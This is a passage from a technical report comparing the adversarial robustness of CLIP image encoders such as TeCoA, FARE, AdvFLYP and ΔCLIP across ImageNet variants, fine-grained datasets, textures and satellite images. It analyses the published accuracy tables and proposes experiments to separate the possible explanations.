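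Four domains are very few for judging a predictor, and pretraining may explain this result. The network had learned from more than a million ImageNet photographs before the experiment began, so photographs were unseen only in the later training. The FID measured the photographs' distance from the art, cartoons and sketches, but not from ImageNet. A similar comparison for CLIP would also leave out its original training images, because they are not public.

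### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' numbers are much closer than their conclusions. Robust accuracy drops by an average of 24 points across the five datasets in the table, within the 18 to 27 points that Li and colleagues found. Alhamoud and colleagues see a large gain because they compare the result with the near-zero robustness of ordinary training, while Li and colleagues see a large loss because they compare it with the source score.

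We can't tell from these results whether training on several domains reduced the drop, because the networks, datasets and radii all differ, and neither study compared training the same network on one domain with training it on several.

Both studies also find that greater robustness at the source goes with greater robustness elsewhere. At 2/255, TRADES was more robust than the simpler method on both source and unseen domains for all five datasets. Alhamoud and colleagues tested four of the datasets at 4/255. TRADES was more robust on both source and unseen domains for VLCS and TerraIncognita. PACS also fits the pattern, because TRADES was much less robust on both. The only exception was OfficeHome, where TRADES was slightly less robust at the source and slightly more robust on the unseen domain, but both differences were small enough that they could have come from variation between training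 runs.

FID's failure doesn't contradict the straight lines either, because they are used for different problems. A line helps predict which of many models will do best on one shift, whereas FID is supposed to be a way to compare many datasets for one model. Drawing a line for a new dataset requires first testing a range of models on it, so we can't tell how hard that dataset will be from a source score alone.

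### CLIP encoders on ImageNet variants

With CLIP encoders, the training data can differ much more than in OODRobustBench. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares TeCoA and FARE encoders, which were made robust by training on ImageNet, with its own ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP's image encoder was trained from the start on perturbed images from DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. The robust accuracies are measured at radius 4/255, and the radius after each encoder's name is the one used in training.

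| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-S | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, 2/255 | 17.4% | 10.7% | 25.9% | 1.2% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 35.4% | 23.3% | 40.7% | 2.6% | 30.9% | 9.7% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 35.7% | 22.7% | 36.7% | 2.1% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 42.5% | 30.6% | 41.9% | 3.0% | 34.3% | 13.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 60.0% | 49.4% | 81.5% | 21.6% | 57.4% | 42.9% |

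Among the four fine-tuned encoders, the ImageNet score predicts scores on the ImageNet variants well. The second and third encoders have almost the same score on ImageNet and differ by at most 4 points on any variant. Scores on different variants are harder to compare. ImageNet-R, for example, has only 200 classes, which makes it easier than a test with 1,000.

ΔCLIP is far above the trend. A line fitted to the four fine-tuned encoders, using their average over the four variants in OODRobustBench, predicts 30% for an encoder with ΔCLIP's ImageNet score. ΔCLIP averages 49%, an AER of about 19 points. The line would predict only 48% even for an encoder that scored 100% on ImageNet. Four encoders are too few for a precise line, but only a very large error could explain a 19-point gap.

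This doesn't directly disprove the 43% ceiling, which also includes corruptions. The cause is also unclear, because ΔCLIP is larger, takes larger images and had far more training on perturbed images. Its training images from the web probably also include many paintings and drawings, so the style of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S would be less new to it.

Xing and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in 2026 by training the same small encoder, ViT-B/32, once with PMG-AFT on ImageNet and once with the regularised version of AdvFLYP on about as many web images. The table gives robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255.

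| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, robust | AdvFLYP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 61.74% | 52.43% | 39.42% | 31.15% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10% | 59.94% | 60.40% | 40.95% | 42.45% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71% | 12.32% | 13.32% | 3.01% | 4.04% |
| ImageNet-S | 39.47% | 36.91% | 37.07% | 25.07% | 25.36% |
| ObjectNet | 33.28% | 21.47% | 22.36% | 9.61% | 10.72% |

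PMG-AFT leads AdvFLYP by more than 8 points on ImageNet. Given the slope of about 0.5 in the lines above, AdvFLYP should be about 4 points behind on the four variants, but it is slightly ahead on all of them, by one point on average. This lead is too small to show that AdvFLYP is better, especially with one training run of each, but PMG-AFT's large lead on ImageNet clearly does not carry over to the variants.

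Most of that lead seems to come from learning to classify ImageNet photographs. PMG-AFT's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 9 points higher than AdvFLYP's and 2 points higher than the original CLIP's. On the variants, the clean accuracies of PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP are within about a point. Xing and colleagues suggest that PMG-AFT has in some way memorised ImageNet's data distribution. The two methods also use different losses, so the training images may not fully explain the lead.

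Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes are also in ImageNet, so it is a partial test of familiar classes. The attack was also not at full strength, since it left the original CLIP with 6% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 5% on ImageNet-S. Neither point explains why the lead also disappears on ImageNet-A, where all the classes come from ImageNet and the attack left the original CLIP with 0.09% accuracy.

A robustness score on ImageNet can help to choose between encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet, but it favours them over encoders trained on other data. ImageNet-V2 may not correct for this, because its photographs are so similar to the originals. When both are trained at 4/255, TeCoA leads FARE by 7.1 points on ImageNet and 7.3 on ImageNet-V2, but by 3.4 on both sketches and ObjectNet and 1.2 on ImageNet-R. Sketches, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R are better for a quick check.

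## Results on everyday objects, scenes and fine-grained categories

A single encoder's robust accuracy can range from 8% to 90% across datasets whose classes and images both differ from those it was trained on. The 2024 results below are for the large encoder ViT-L/14, which Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255 and attacked at 2/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | FARE, robust | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
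|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 89.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Caltech101 | 83.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2% | 87.1% | 72.4% | 76.1% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 77.7% | 57.3% | 79.6% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 56.5% | 36.5% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 63.8% | 30.0% | 37.9% | 17.9% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.8% | 5.0% |

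The attack lowers the accuracy of FARE's encoder by 6 points on STL-10 and 8 on Caltech101. On Stanford Cars, it lowers accuracy by 34 points, removing more than half of the correct answers, and on FGVC Aircraft it removes almost two thirds of them.

The next table gives results for the small encoder ViT-B/32. In 2026, Xing and colleagues trained it at radius 1/255 and attacked it with AutoAttack at the same radius. The encoder, radii and attack all differ from those in the first table, so individual scores can't be compared across the two tables.

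| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 96.4% | 91.5% | 74.9% | 90.7% | 74.9% |
| Caltech101 | 86.2% | 81.3% | 68.3% | 83.8% | 70.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.3% | 82.0% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 56.0% |
| Caltech256 | 82.0% | 76.8% | 58.2% | 77.0% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 70.6% | 35.4% | 74.2% | 44.4% |
| SUN397 | 58.9% | 53.3% | 28.6% | 55.6% | 32.9% |
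| Food101 | 83.8% | 55.8% | 25.3% | 64.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2% | 40.1% | 18.0% | 48.9% | 23.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.1% | 34.1% | 11.8% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 20.2% | 13.4% | 4.5% | 16.1% | 5.7% |
| Country211 | 15.3% | 8.1% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 3.2% |

All four robust encoders rank the seven datasets that appear in both tables in the same order, from STL-10 down to FGVC Aircraft. The encoders were trained with three quite different methods, so the order can't depend much on the method.

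The original CLIP's clean accuracy predicts most of this order. Across the 11 datasets in the second table, its rank correlation with TeCoA's robust accuracy is 0.95, where 1 would mean identical orders. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an encoder can't be robust on images it already gets wrong. But the correlation with TeCoA's retention (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) is still 0.86. Running the original CLIP on a new dataset of photographs can therefore give a rough idea of how a robust encoder will do on it.

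Food101 is the clearest exception. The original CLIP does almost as well on it as on Oxford Pets, but TeCoA training lowers clean accuracy on Food101 by 28 points, and the attack lowers it by another 31. On Country211, CLIP has low accuracy even without an attack, because a photograph of a beach, for example, often contains nothing that identifies the country. An attack therefore can't lower its accuracy much further.

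### Overlap with ImageNet's classes

Oxford Pets is a fine-grained dataset, but its results are closer to those on Caltech101 than to those on cars or aircraft. This is probably because ImageNet contains most of the dog breeds in Oxford Pets but hardly any car or aircraft models.

If that is right, training on other images should help less on pets and more on cars. The results for AdvFLYP, which learns from web images, fit this prediction. Under a ten-step PGD attack, it scores 56.8% on Oxford Pets, compared with 61.2% for TeCoA, and 24.3% on Stanford Cars, compared with 13.8% for TeCoA. Oxford Pets is the only one of the 11 datasets where TeCoA is clearly ahead.

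However, AdvFLYP's clean accuracy on Stanford Cars is also 11 points higher than TeCoA's, and the attack lowers each encoder's accuracy by about 22 points. Training on ImageNet seems to have damaged the encoder's ability to tell cars apart, rather than made cars especially vulnerable to attack. Xing and colleagues saw a smaller loss without adversarial training. After they fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 unperturbed ImageNet images, clean accuracy fell from 52.1% to 46.6% on Stanford Cars and from 83.8% to 78.0% on Food101. After fine-tuning on 100,000 web pairs instead, it was 52.9% on Stanford Cars and 83.1% on Food101.

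TeCoA and AdvFLYP also use different losses. A closer comparison is between the two regularised encoders that Xing and colleagues trained with the same contrastive loss, one on ImageNet photographs with machine-written captions and one on web pairs. These are their robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 1/255:

| Dataset | Captioned ImageNet | Web pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 65.0% | 59.9% | +5.1 |
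| STL-10 | 82.4% | 78.5% | +3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.1% | 26.0% | +0.1 |
| Food101 | 37.3% | 37.5% | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.7% | 50.2% | −0.4 |
| Caltech101 | 71.8% | 72.5% | −0.7 |
| Country211 | 2.7% | 3.5% | −0.8 |
| Caltech256 | 60.4% | 61.3% | −0.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 4.8% | 5.7% | −1.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 19.3% | 24.6% | −5.3 |
| SUN397 | 29.0% | 34.4% | −5.5 |

Training on ImageNet helps on pets and on STL-10, whose pictures come from the same collection, and does worse on cars and scenes. This is good evidence that overlap with the training data has an effect, but the effect is only about five points, while the gap between pets and cars is 35 to 46 points. Training on ImageNet also doesn't help on CIFAR-10, though nearly all CIFAR-10 classes have counterparts in ImageNet.

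PMG-AFT, trained on the same ImageNet photographs with class names, reached only 29.9% on Food101. Using captions and the contrastive loss raised that to 37.3%, and switching to web pairs added almost nothing. Much of the weakness on food therefore came from how the encoder was trained on ImageNet, not from a shortage of food photographs.

TeCoA's robust accuracy also falls faster on Oxford Pets than on Caltech256 as the attack gets stronger. It is slightly higher on Oxford Pets at 1/255, but lower at 2/255 (29.6% against 36.1%) and at 4/255 (1.6% against 8.6%). TeCoA therefore classifies many pet images correctly at 1/255 by only a small margin.

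### Larger encoders do much better on cars

If robustness on cars required car models in the robust training data, a different starting encoder would not help much. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) provides a test of this by comparing three encoders trained with FARE on ImageNet at 2/255 and attacked at the same radius. The first is the ViT-L/14 encoder from Schlarmann and colleagues, which started from OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers trained the other two, starting from the larger ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 encoders of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. OpenCLIP's developers had trained these two on about two billion public image-text pairs from the web.

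| | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars, original encoder, clean | 77.5% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Stanford Cars, robust encoder, clean | 71.6% | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| Stanford Cars, robust | 27.8% | 55.6% | 52.1% |
| Oxford Pets, robust encoder, clean | 91.9% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| Oxford Pets, robust | 69.0% | 66.0% | 57.5% |
| Caltech101, robust | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 65.6% | 65.0% | 62.6% |
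| FGVC Aircraft, robust | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.0% |

Robust accuracy on Stanford Cars doubles from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14, even though ImageNet contains no additional car models. ViT-H/14 also had only half the standard number of robust training steps, because computing power was limited. On ViT-L/14, retention is 0.75 for pets and 0.39 for cars. On ViT-g/14, it is 0.62 for pets and 0.59 for cars, so the gap almost disappears.

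Cars are therefore not inherently hard to defend, and overlap with ImageNet is not necessary for high robust accuracy on them. The likely reason for the gain is that the OpenCLIP encoders were much better at telling car models apart to begin with. The same change of encoder did nothing for aircraft. (The text encoders in these tests had extra training against misspelled text, but the attack changed only the images.)

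### How far an attack must move an image's vector

An encoder that tells classes apart better should be harder to attack, because the correct class outscores the others by more. But the difficulty of an attack also depends on the distance between the class names' vectors.

As before, $r$ is the image's vector, and $s_y$ and $s_j$ are the prompt vectors of the correct class and a wrong one, all scaled to length one. The correct class leads by

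$$m_j=(s_y-s_j)\cdot r.$$

A shift of $\Delta r$ changes this lead by $(s_y-s_j)\cdot\Delta r$. For a shift of a given length, the lead falls fastest when the shift points directly from $s_y$ towards $s_j$, and it then falls by $\|s_y-s_j\|\,\|\Delta r\|$. To make class $j$ draw level, the attack therefore needs a shift of at least

$$\|\Delta r\|\ \ge\ \frac{m_j}{\|s_y-s_j\|},\qquad \|s_y-s_j\|=\sqrt{2-2c_j},$$

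where $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the two prompts. The prediction is safe as long as the shift stays below the smallest of these ratios over all the wrong classes.

In the fruit example, pear led apple by 0.03. If the two prompts have a similarity of 0.90, the distance between them is 0.45, and an attack must shift the image's vector by at least 0.067 to change the prediction. Xing and colleagues measured how far attacks turned the vectors of 256 ImageNet images, and found an average angle of 0.586 radians for the original CLIP and 0.098 for AdvFLYP with both regularisers. An angle as small as 0.098 produces a shift of about the same size, so even the robust encoder could misclassify the pear if the attack moved its vector in the right direction.

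#### Why close class names don't settle the matter

For the same lead, closer names make an attack harder, because the necessary shift is the lead divided by the distance between the names. If the lead stays at 0.03 and the similarity of the prompts rises to 0.98, the distance shrinks to 0.20 and the necessary shift grows to 0.15. So the fact that names such as "Boeing 737-700" and "Boeing 737-800" have nearly the same vector does not explain why aircraft are fragile.

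In practice, the lead usually shrinks as well. If $\phi$ is the angle between the image's vector and the direction from $s_j$ to $s_y$, the lead is $\|s_y-s_j\|\cos\phi$. Dividing by the distance leaves

$$\frac{m_j}{\|s_y-s_j\|}=\cos\phi.$$

The shift needed to change the answer depends on how strongly the image's vector points along the direction that separates the two names, not on how far apart the names are. Two versions of an airliner, for example, may differ mainly in the length of the fuselage. If the image encoder barely encodes that difference, a small shift is enough to change the answer.

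#### What LAAT found about text similarity

*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does find that close text vectors lower accuracy, but in a different setting. For five of CLIP's text encoders, the CIFAR-100 class names had an average similarity of 0.70 to 0.78. The researchers adversarially trained a separate image network to move each image's vector towards the text vector of its class. After 200 epochs, its accuracy was far below that of a network with evenly spread target vectors.

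LAAT spreads CLIP's text vectors apart before training. It treats them as points on a sphere, rotates the cluster so that its centre is at the pole, and multiplies every point's angle from the pole by the same factor, chosen so that the farthest point reaches the equator. Names that were close remain relatively close, but the average similarity falls to between 0.20 and 0.25.

In tests with five unseen CIFAR-100 classes at a time, where random guessing gives 20%, spreading the vectors raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 27.9% to 32.7%. Using cross-entropy instead of pulling each image towards its text vector raised it to 37.7%. Adding a term that keeps the vectors of clean and perturbed images similar raised it to 40.1%.

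The formula above shows why spreading could help there. If training succeeded completely, each image's vector would lie exactly on its text vector. The lead over class $j$ would then be $1-c_j$, and the necessary shift would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c_j}{2}}.$$

For the text encoder of ViT-B/32, spreading nearly doubles the distance that the attack has to cover, from 0.33 to 0.63, calculated using the average similarities.

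*Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports an average similarity of only 0.285 between CLIP's image vectors and their text vectors, so the two are far apart. The text vectors of even random Wikipedia sentences have a high average similarity to one another, which suggests that CLIP's text vectors share a large common component. That component cancels out of $s_y-s_j$, the difference between the scores of two classes, so a high average similarity between text vectors is a poor measure of how easily an attack can confuse two classes in zero-shot classification.

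The similarity figures also cover only CIFAR-100, so they don't show whether the names in FGVC Aircraft are closer together than those in Oxford Pets, or whether such a difference would predict robustness. A ViT-B/16 trained with LAAT on ImageNet had a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 49.4% on STL-10, 37.9% on Caltech101, 28.8% on Oxford Pets, 24.0% on Caltech256, 7.3% on CIFAR-100 and 5.2% on SUN397. TeCoA ranked the datasets in almost the same order in the tests by Xing and colleagues, so spreading the text vectors did not noticeably change the ranking.

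### The number of classes

Each additional class gives the attacker another possible wrong answer, so on the same images, more classes can only reduce the shift an attack needs.

The number of classes seems to have a small effect on retention (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) compared with the differences between datasets. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, but its images are the same size and come from the same collection. TeCoA's robust accuracy at 1/255 is 35.4% on CIFAR-10 and 18.0% on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy falls almost in proportion, from 70.6% to 40.1%, so retention falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. The additional classes mostly make the images harder to classify even without an attack.

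Across the 11 datasets, having fewer classes is only weakly associated with higher robust accuracy for TeCoA (rank correlation 0.35). Its robust accuracy is higher on SUN397, which has the most classes (397), than on Food101, which has 101. It is also far higher on Caltech256 than on FGVC Aircraft, which has 100 classes.

### Image resolution

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 make an unusually good comparison because they share nine of their ten classes; CIFAR-10 has frogs where STL-10 has monkeys. The class names, the number of classes and the overlap with ImageNet are nearly the same, yet TeCoA's robust accuracy at 1/255 is 35.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on STL-10. Almost all of that gap must come from differences between the images.

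The most visible difference between the datasets is image size, which is 32 by 32 pixels in CIFAR-10 and 96 by 96 in STL-10. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked both at these sizes, and the attack did much more damage on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker could change nine times as many values in an STL-10 image. A small, blurry picture probably gives the encoder weaker evidence for the correct class, so that class's score is closer to the others and easier for an attacker to push below them. *Language-Driven Anchors* also suggests low resolution as a reason for its weak result on CIFAR-100.

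Resolution may not explain the whole gap, because STL-10's images also come from the same collection as the robust training data. Small original images cannot explain the results on cars and aircraft either, because most of those photographs are larger than the encoder's input. However, shrinking them to 224 by 224 pixels could remove details that distinguish one car or aircraft model from another.

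### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The figures support a modest effect of class overlap, and they strongly suggest that something about CIFAR's images makes them easier to attack. If the original encoder often scores the correct class only slightly above the runner-up, that would explain why its clean accuracy predicts the order of the datasets so well and why a better encoder helps so much on cars. This is a conjecture, because the published results give only accuracies. The effect of close class names on zero-shot robustness is untested.

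Robust accuracy alone can't distinguish small leads from weaker protection. The most useful experiment for separating them needs no new training. For every correctly classified image, a researcher could use the formula above to calculate the smallest shift in the vector that would change the answer, then measure how far an attack moves the vector. If aircraft need smaller shifts than pets but the attack moves both equally far, the robust training has carried over and the low score reflects small leads. If the attack moves aircraft further, the protection has carried over less well.

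A proper test of class overlap would train two encoders with the same method and number of steps, one on all of ImageNet and the other on ImageNet with the cats and dogs replaced by an equal number of other photographs. If the second encoder had lower robust accuracy on Oxford Pets but not on Stanford Cars, that would isolate the effect of overlap. Repeating the test with FARE and TeCoA would show whether the class names matter or the photographs are enough, since FARE never uses the names.

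A test of text similarity should keep the encoder and images fixed, change the wording of the classes, and run a new attack for each wording, because perturbations made for one wording often fail on another. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations against the standard prompt, then tested them on a similarity score that compares parts of the image with longer descriptions. The perturbations reduced that score in only 28.6% of cases.

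Two simple tests remain. Shrinking STL-10 to 32 by 32 pixels and attacking it again on the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10 would show how much of the gap between the two datasets comes from resolution. Attacking Caltech256 with random subsets of 10, 50 and 100 classes would measure the effect of the number of classes, as long as each comparison uses the same images.

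## Results on textures, satellite images and tissue slides

Robust encoders do badly on textures, satellite images and tissue slides, each for a different reason. The figures below are for the FARE encoder from the previous section, a ViT-L/14 that Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and attacked at 2/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | FARE, robust | Clean cost | Attack loss |
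|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 55.2% | 43.8% | 28.3% | 11.4 | 15.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 62.6% | 18.3% | 12.8% | 44.3 | 5.5 |
| PCAM (tissue) | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 2.0 | −0.2 |

On textures, robust training and the attack each remove some of the correct answers. On satellite images, robust training removes most of them even without an attack. On tissue slides, the original CLIP could barely do the task, so there was little performance to lose.

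### Textures

Each image in DTD has one of 47 adjectives as its label, and several of these overlap in meaning. A picture of parallel stripes could reasonably be "striped", "lined" or "banded", which helps explain why even the original CLIP gets little more than half of the images right.

The choice of robust training has almost no effect on robust accuracy at 2/255.

| Training, ViT-L/14 | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
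|---|---|---|---|
| FARE at 2/255 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| TeCoA at 2/255 | 44.4% | 27.0% | 14.7% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 43.8% | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 38.0% | 26.5% | 16.4% |

The four encoders' robust accuracies at 2/255 are within two points of each other, which is less than the sampling error, but their clean accuracies range from 38% to 50%. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 has the highest clean accuracy, so it is the best choice if attacks are expected only at 2/255. It is the weakest of the four against attacks at 4/255.

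Accuracy on textures holds up fairly well as attacks get stronger. When Xing and colleagues doubled the radius of AutoAttack from 1/255 to 2/255, their small TeCoA encoder kept 59% of its robust accuracy on the texture dataset DTD, the fourth-highest share among 14 datasets. At 1/255 the encoder classified 20.9% of textures correctly, far fewer than the 60.0% of images in Oxford Pets, but at 4/255 it classified 3.1% of textures and 1.6% of pets correctly. When Wang and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack without changing the radius, PMG-AFT's accuracy fell from 34.4% to 23.6% on textures and from 33.6% to 12.8% on pets.

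DTD may contain some images that are hard to attack and others that are easy. Changing each pixel's value by a few steps can't hide a chessboard or large polka dots, but a slight change is enough to get an image on the border between "lined" and "banded" misclassified. Robust accuracy for each of the 47 classes would show whether this is right. It would also help to know which wrong labels the attacks produce, because a change from "striped" to "lined" would do little harm in most uses.

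Training on web images and texts improves robust accuracy on textures, but only by preserving clean accuracy. AdvFLYP without regularisers is 4.0 points ahead of TeCoA on unaltered textures and 3.9 points ahead under AutoAttack at 1/255, so the attack lowers the accuracy of both by about 12.5 points. AdvFLYP may remain better at telling textures apart because web texts contain many adjectives, while ImageNet's class names are mostly nouns. The regularised encoder trained on ImageNet photographs with machine-written captions has a robust accuracy of 23.3%, about halfway between PMG-AFT (21.8%) and the regularised AdvFLYP (25.0%).

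A larger encoder helps less on textures than on cars. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, the original ViT-H/14 scores 13 points higher than ViT-L/14 on unaltered textures, and 16 points higher after robust training. Under attack at 2/255, that lead shrinks to 7 points (32.5% versus 25.3%). ViT-g/14's lead after robust training shrinks from 13 points to 3 under the same attack.

#### Do robust encoders ignore texture?

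A common idea is that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, because small changes to pixels can alter a fine surface pattern but can't move the outline of a dog. If robust encoders had stopped using texture, they should do especially badly on DTD even without an attack.

The table shows the share of the original CLIP's clean accuracy that each encoder trained at 4/255 lost. These shares were calculated for this report from the scores that Schlarmann and colleagues published.

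| Dataset | Lost by FARE | Lost by TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 5% | 9% |
| Stanford Cars | 18% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21% | 29% |
| DTD | 21% | 31% |
| Flowers102 | 27% | 52% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31% | 63% |

The gap between sketches and textures fits the idea, since a sketch has outlines and hardly any surface, but it may also arise because the sketches show ImageNet's own classes, which the robust training covered. Datasets with mostly new classes make a fairer comparison, and among those DTD is in the middle for FARE and near the top for TeCoA. The results for the ViT-B/32 encoders are consistent with this. TeCoA training at 1/255 lowered accuracy on DTD by 17% of its original value, the same share as for the average of all 14 datasets, and FARE training left it unchanged at 40.1%.

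These results give no evidence that robust training harms the recognition of textures more than that of other images. They don't rule out a shift towards relying on shape, because many DTD patterns, such as spirals and zigzags, have shapes of their own. A more direct test uses images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and counts how often the encoder labels them "cat" or "elephant". Running the original CLIP and its robust versions on the same images would show whether robust training changed how much they rely on shape relative to texture.

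### Satellite images

EuroSAT covers ten types of land use, including forest, highway, pasture and two kinds of cropland. The studies below used different encoders and training methods, but clean accuracy falls steeply in all of them. They measured robust accuracy against AutoAttack or two of its component attacks.

| Encoder and training | Study | Original, clean | Robust encoder, clean | Robust accuracy | Test radius |
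|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, FARE at 4/255 | Schlarmann and colleagues | 62.6% | 18.3% | 12.8% | 2/255 |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA at 4/255 | Schlarmann and colleagues | 62.6% | 22.5% | 8.0% | 2/255 |
| ViT-H/14, FARE at 2/255 | *Robustness in Both Domains* | 72.5% | 34.4% | 7.7% | 2/255 |
| ViT-g/14, FARE at 2/255 | *Robustness in Both Domains* | 65.6% | 29.0% | 4.7% | 2/255 |
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA at 1/255 | Wang and colleagues | 50.8% | 18.9% | 9.7% | 1/255 |
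| ViT-B/32, PMG-AFT at 1/255 | Wang and colleagues | 50.8% | 35.3% | 15.1% | 1/255 |
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA at 1/255 | Xing and colleagues | 38.3% | 27.0% | 13.1% | 1/255 |

The best of these robust encoders correctly classifies only about a third of unaltered satellite images, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten classes. A third is too low for most practical purposes, even without an attack.

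#### Possible causes of the clean collapse

Some of the accuracy loss comes from fine-tuning itself. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on unperturbed TinyImageNet images, its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.6% on EuroSAT but stayed at 41.8% on DTD. That drop accounts for 12 of the 32 points that TeCoA loses on EuroSAT. Xing and colleagues found a smaller drop on EuroSAT, from 38.3% to 35.8% after fine-tuning on unperturbed ImageNet images and to 34.6% with web images, and again no drop on DTD.

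This suggests that on EuroSAT, when CLIP is right, the correct class scores only slightly above the others, so almost any drift in the image vectors changes many of its correct answers. The original CLIP's scores also fit this explanation, since they differ by 12 points between studies of the same encoder, probably because of the prompts. FARE should limit the drift, but only on images like those in ImageNet, its training set, which has few views from above. On ViT-L/14, FARE has lower clean accuracy than TeCoA on EuroSAT at both training radii, although it leads on nearly every other unseen dataset. Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far their encoders' vectors had moved, but only for ImageNet images. Repeating the measurement on EuroSAT would be an easy way to test this explanation.

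The results for larger encoders count against the small-lead explanation. On Stanford Cars, moving from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 raised the original accuracy and reduced the drop in clean accuracy from 5.9 to 2.4 points. On EuroSAT, the original accuracy also rose, by 9 points, but the drop grew from 34.7 to 38.1 points. If ViT-H/14 had larger leads on satellite images, they didn't keep the drop from growing.

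The encoder may instead have lost information it needs. Training teaches it to give nearly the same vector when every pixel value changes by a few steps. Pasture and cropland can differ by little more than a faint shade or a fine pattern of furrows, so an encoder that ignores small changes may ignore those too. Clean accuracy on EuroSAT does fall as the training radius grows, from 25.4% at 2/255 to 18.3% at 4/255 for FARE. However, most of FARE's loss has already occurred at 2/255, and accuracy falls much less on textures, which also depend on fine patterns.

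Training a linear classifier on the frozen robust encoder's vectors, using labelled satellite images, would show whether robust training lost information or only made the vectors drift away from the text prompts. If the classifier did nearly as well as one trained on the original CLIP's vectors, the information would still be there, and users with some labelled images could correct for the drift by training such a classifier themselves. If the classifier did badly, the robust training itself would have to change, for instance by including satellite images.

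#### Why AdvFLYP does worse than TeCoA under attack

Xing and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 encoders with AdvFLYP and TeCoA at 1/255. The AdvFLYP encoder is more robust than the TeCoA encoder on average, but much less robust on EuroSAT.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 27.0% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 24.4% | 14.7% | 12.8% | 9.9% |
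| FARE | 28.7% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| AdvFLYP | 23.8% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| AdvFLYP with both regularisers | 24.4% | 12.9% | 11.5% | 1.8% |

Clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because all five encoders are within five points of each other. Adding the regularisers to AdvFLYP raises clean accuracy by less than a point but more than doubles robust accuracy at 1/255. Both regularisers penalise differences between an image's clean and perturbed versions, whether or not the encoder recognises the image, so they might protect unfamiliar images too. However, the protection hardly extends beyond the training radius, and robust accuracy is only 1.8% at 2/255.

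The choice of training images seems to matter little here. With the contrastive loss and both regularisers, accuracy under AutoAttack is 11.1% after training on captioned ImageNet photographs and 11.5% after training on image-text pairs from the web.

The number of alternatives in each training step could matter more. TeCoA compares every image with all 1,000 ImageNet class names, including landscapes such as "valley", "lakeside" and "seashore". AdvFLYP compares an image with the other texts in a batch of 256 random web pairs, which may not contain a second landscape. TeCoA would then train the encoder more often to resist shifts from one kind of land to another. This is only a guess. Training on captioned ImageNet without the regularisers and reporting the EuroSAT score separately would help to check it.

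TeCoA's advantage may also overstate its robustness. EuroSAT has 27,000 images, with 2,000 to 3,000 in each class, so a model that always predicted the same class would score between 7.4% and 11.1%. TeCoA and PMG-AFT score in that range at 2/255. They can't be predicting the same class for every image, since AutoAttack at 4/255 reduces their accuracy to 0.1% and 0.4%, but they could be assigning most images to a few classes, with predictions that are hard to change at smaller radii.

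The large FARE encoder trained at 4/255 is a stronger candidate for such behaviour. Its accuracy falls only from 12.8% to 11.1% when the attack radius doubles to 4/255, and 11.1% is exactly the share of images in one of the larger classes. An encoder that always gave the same answer could get this score, but so could one that classified every forest image correctly, even under attack, and got everything else wrong. Counting how often the encoder gives each answer to clean images would distinguish the two cases.

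### Tissue slides

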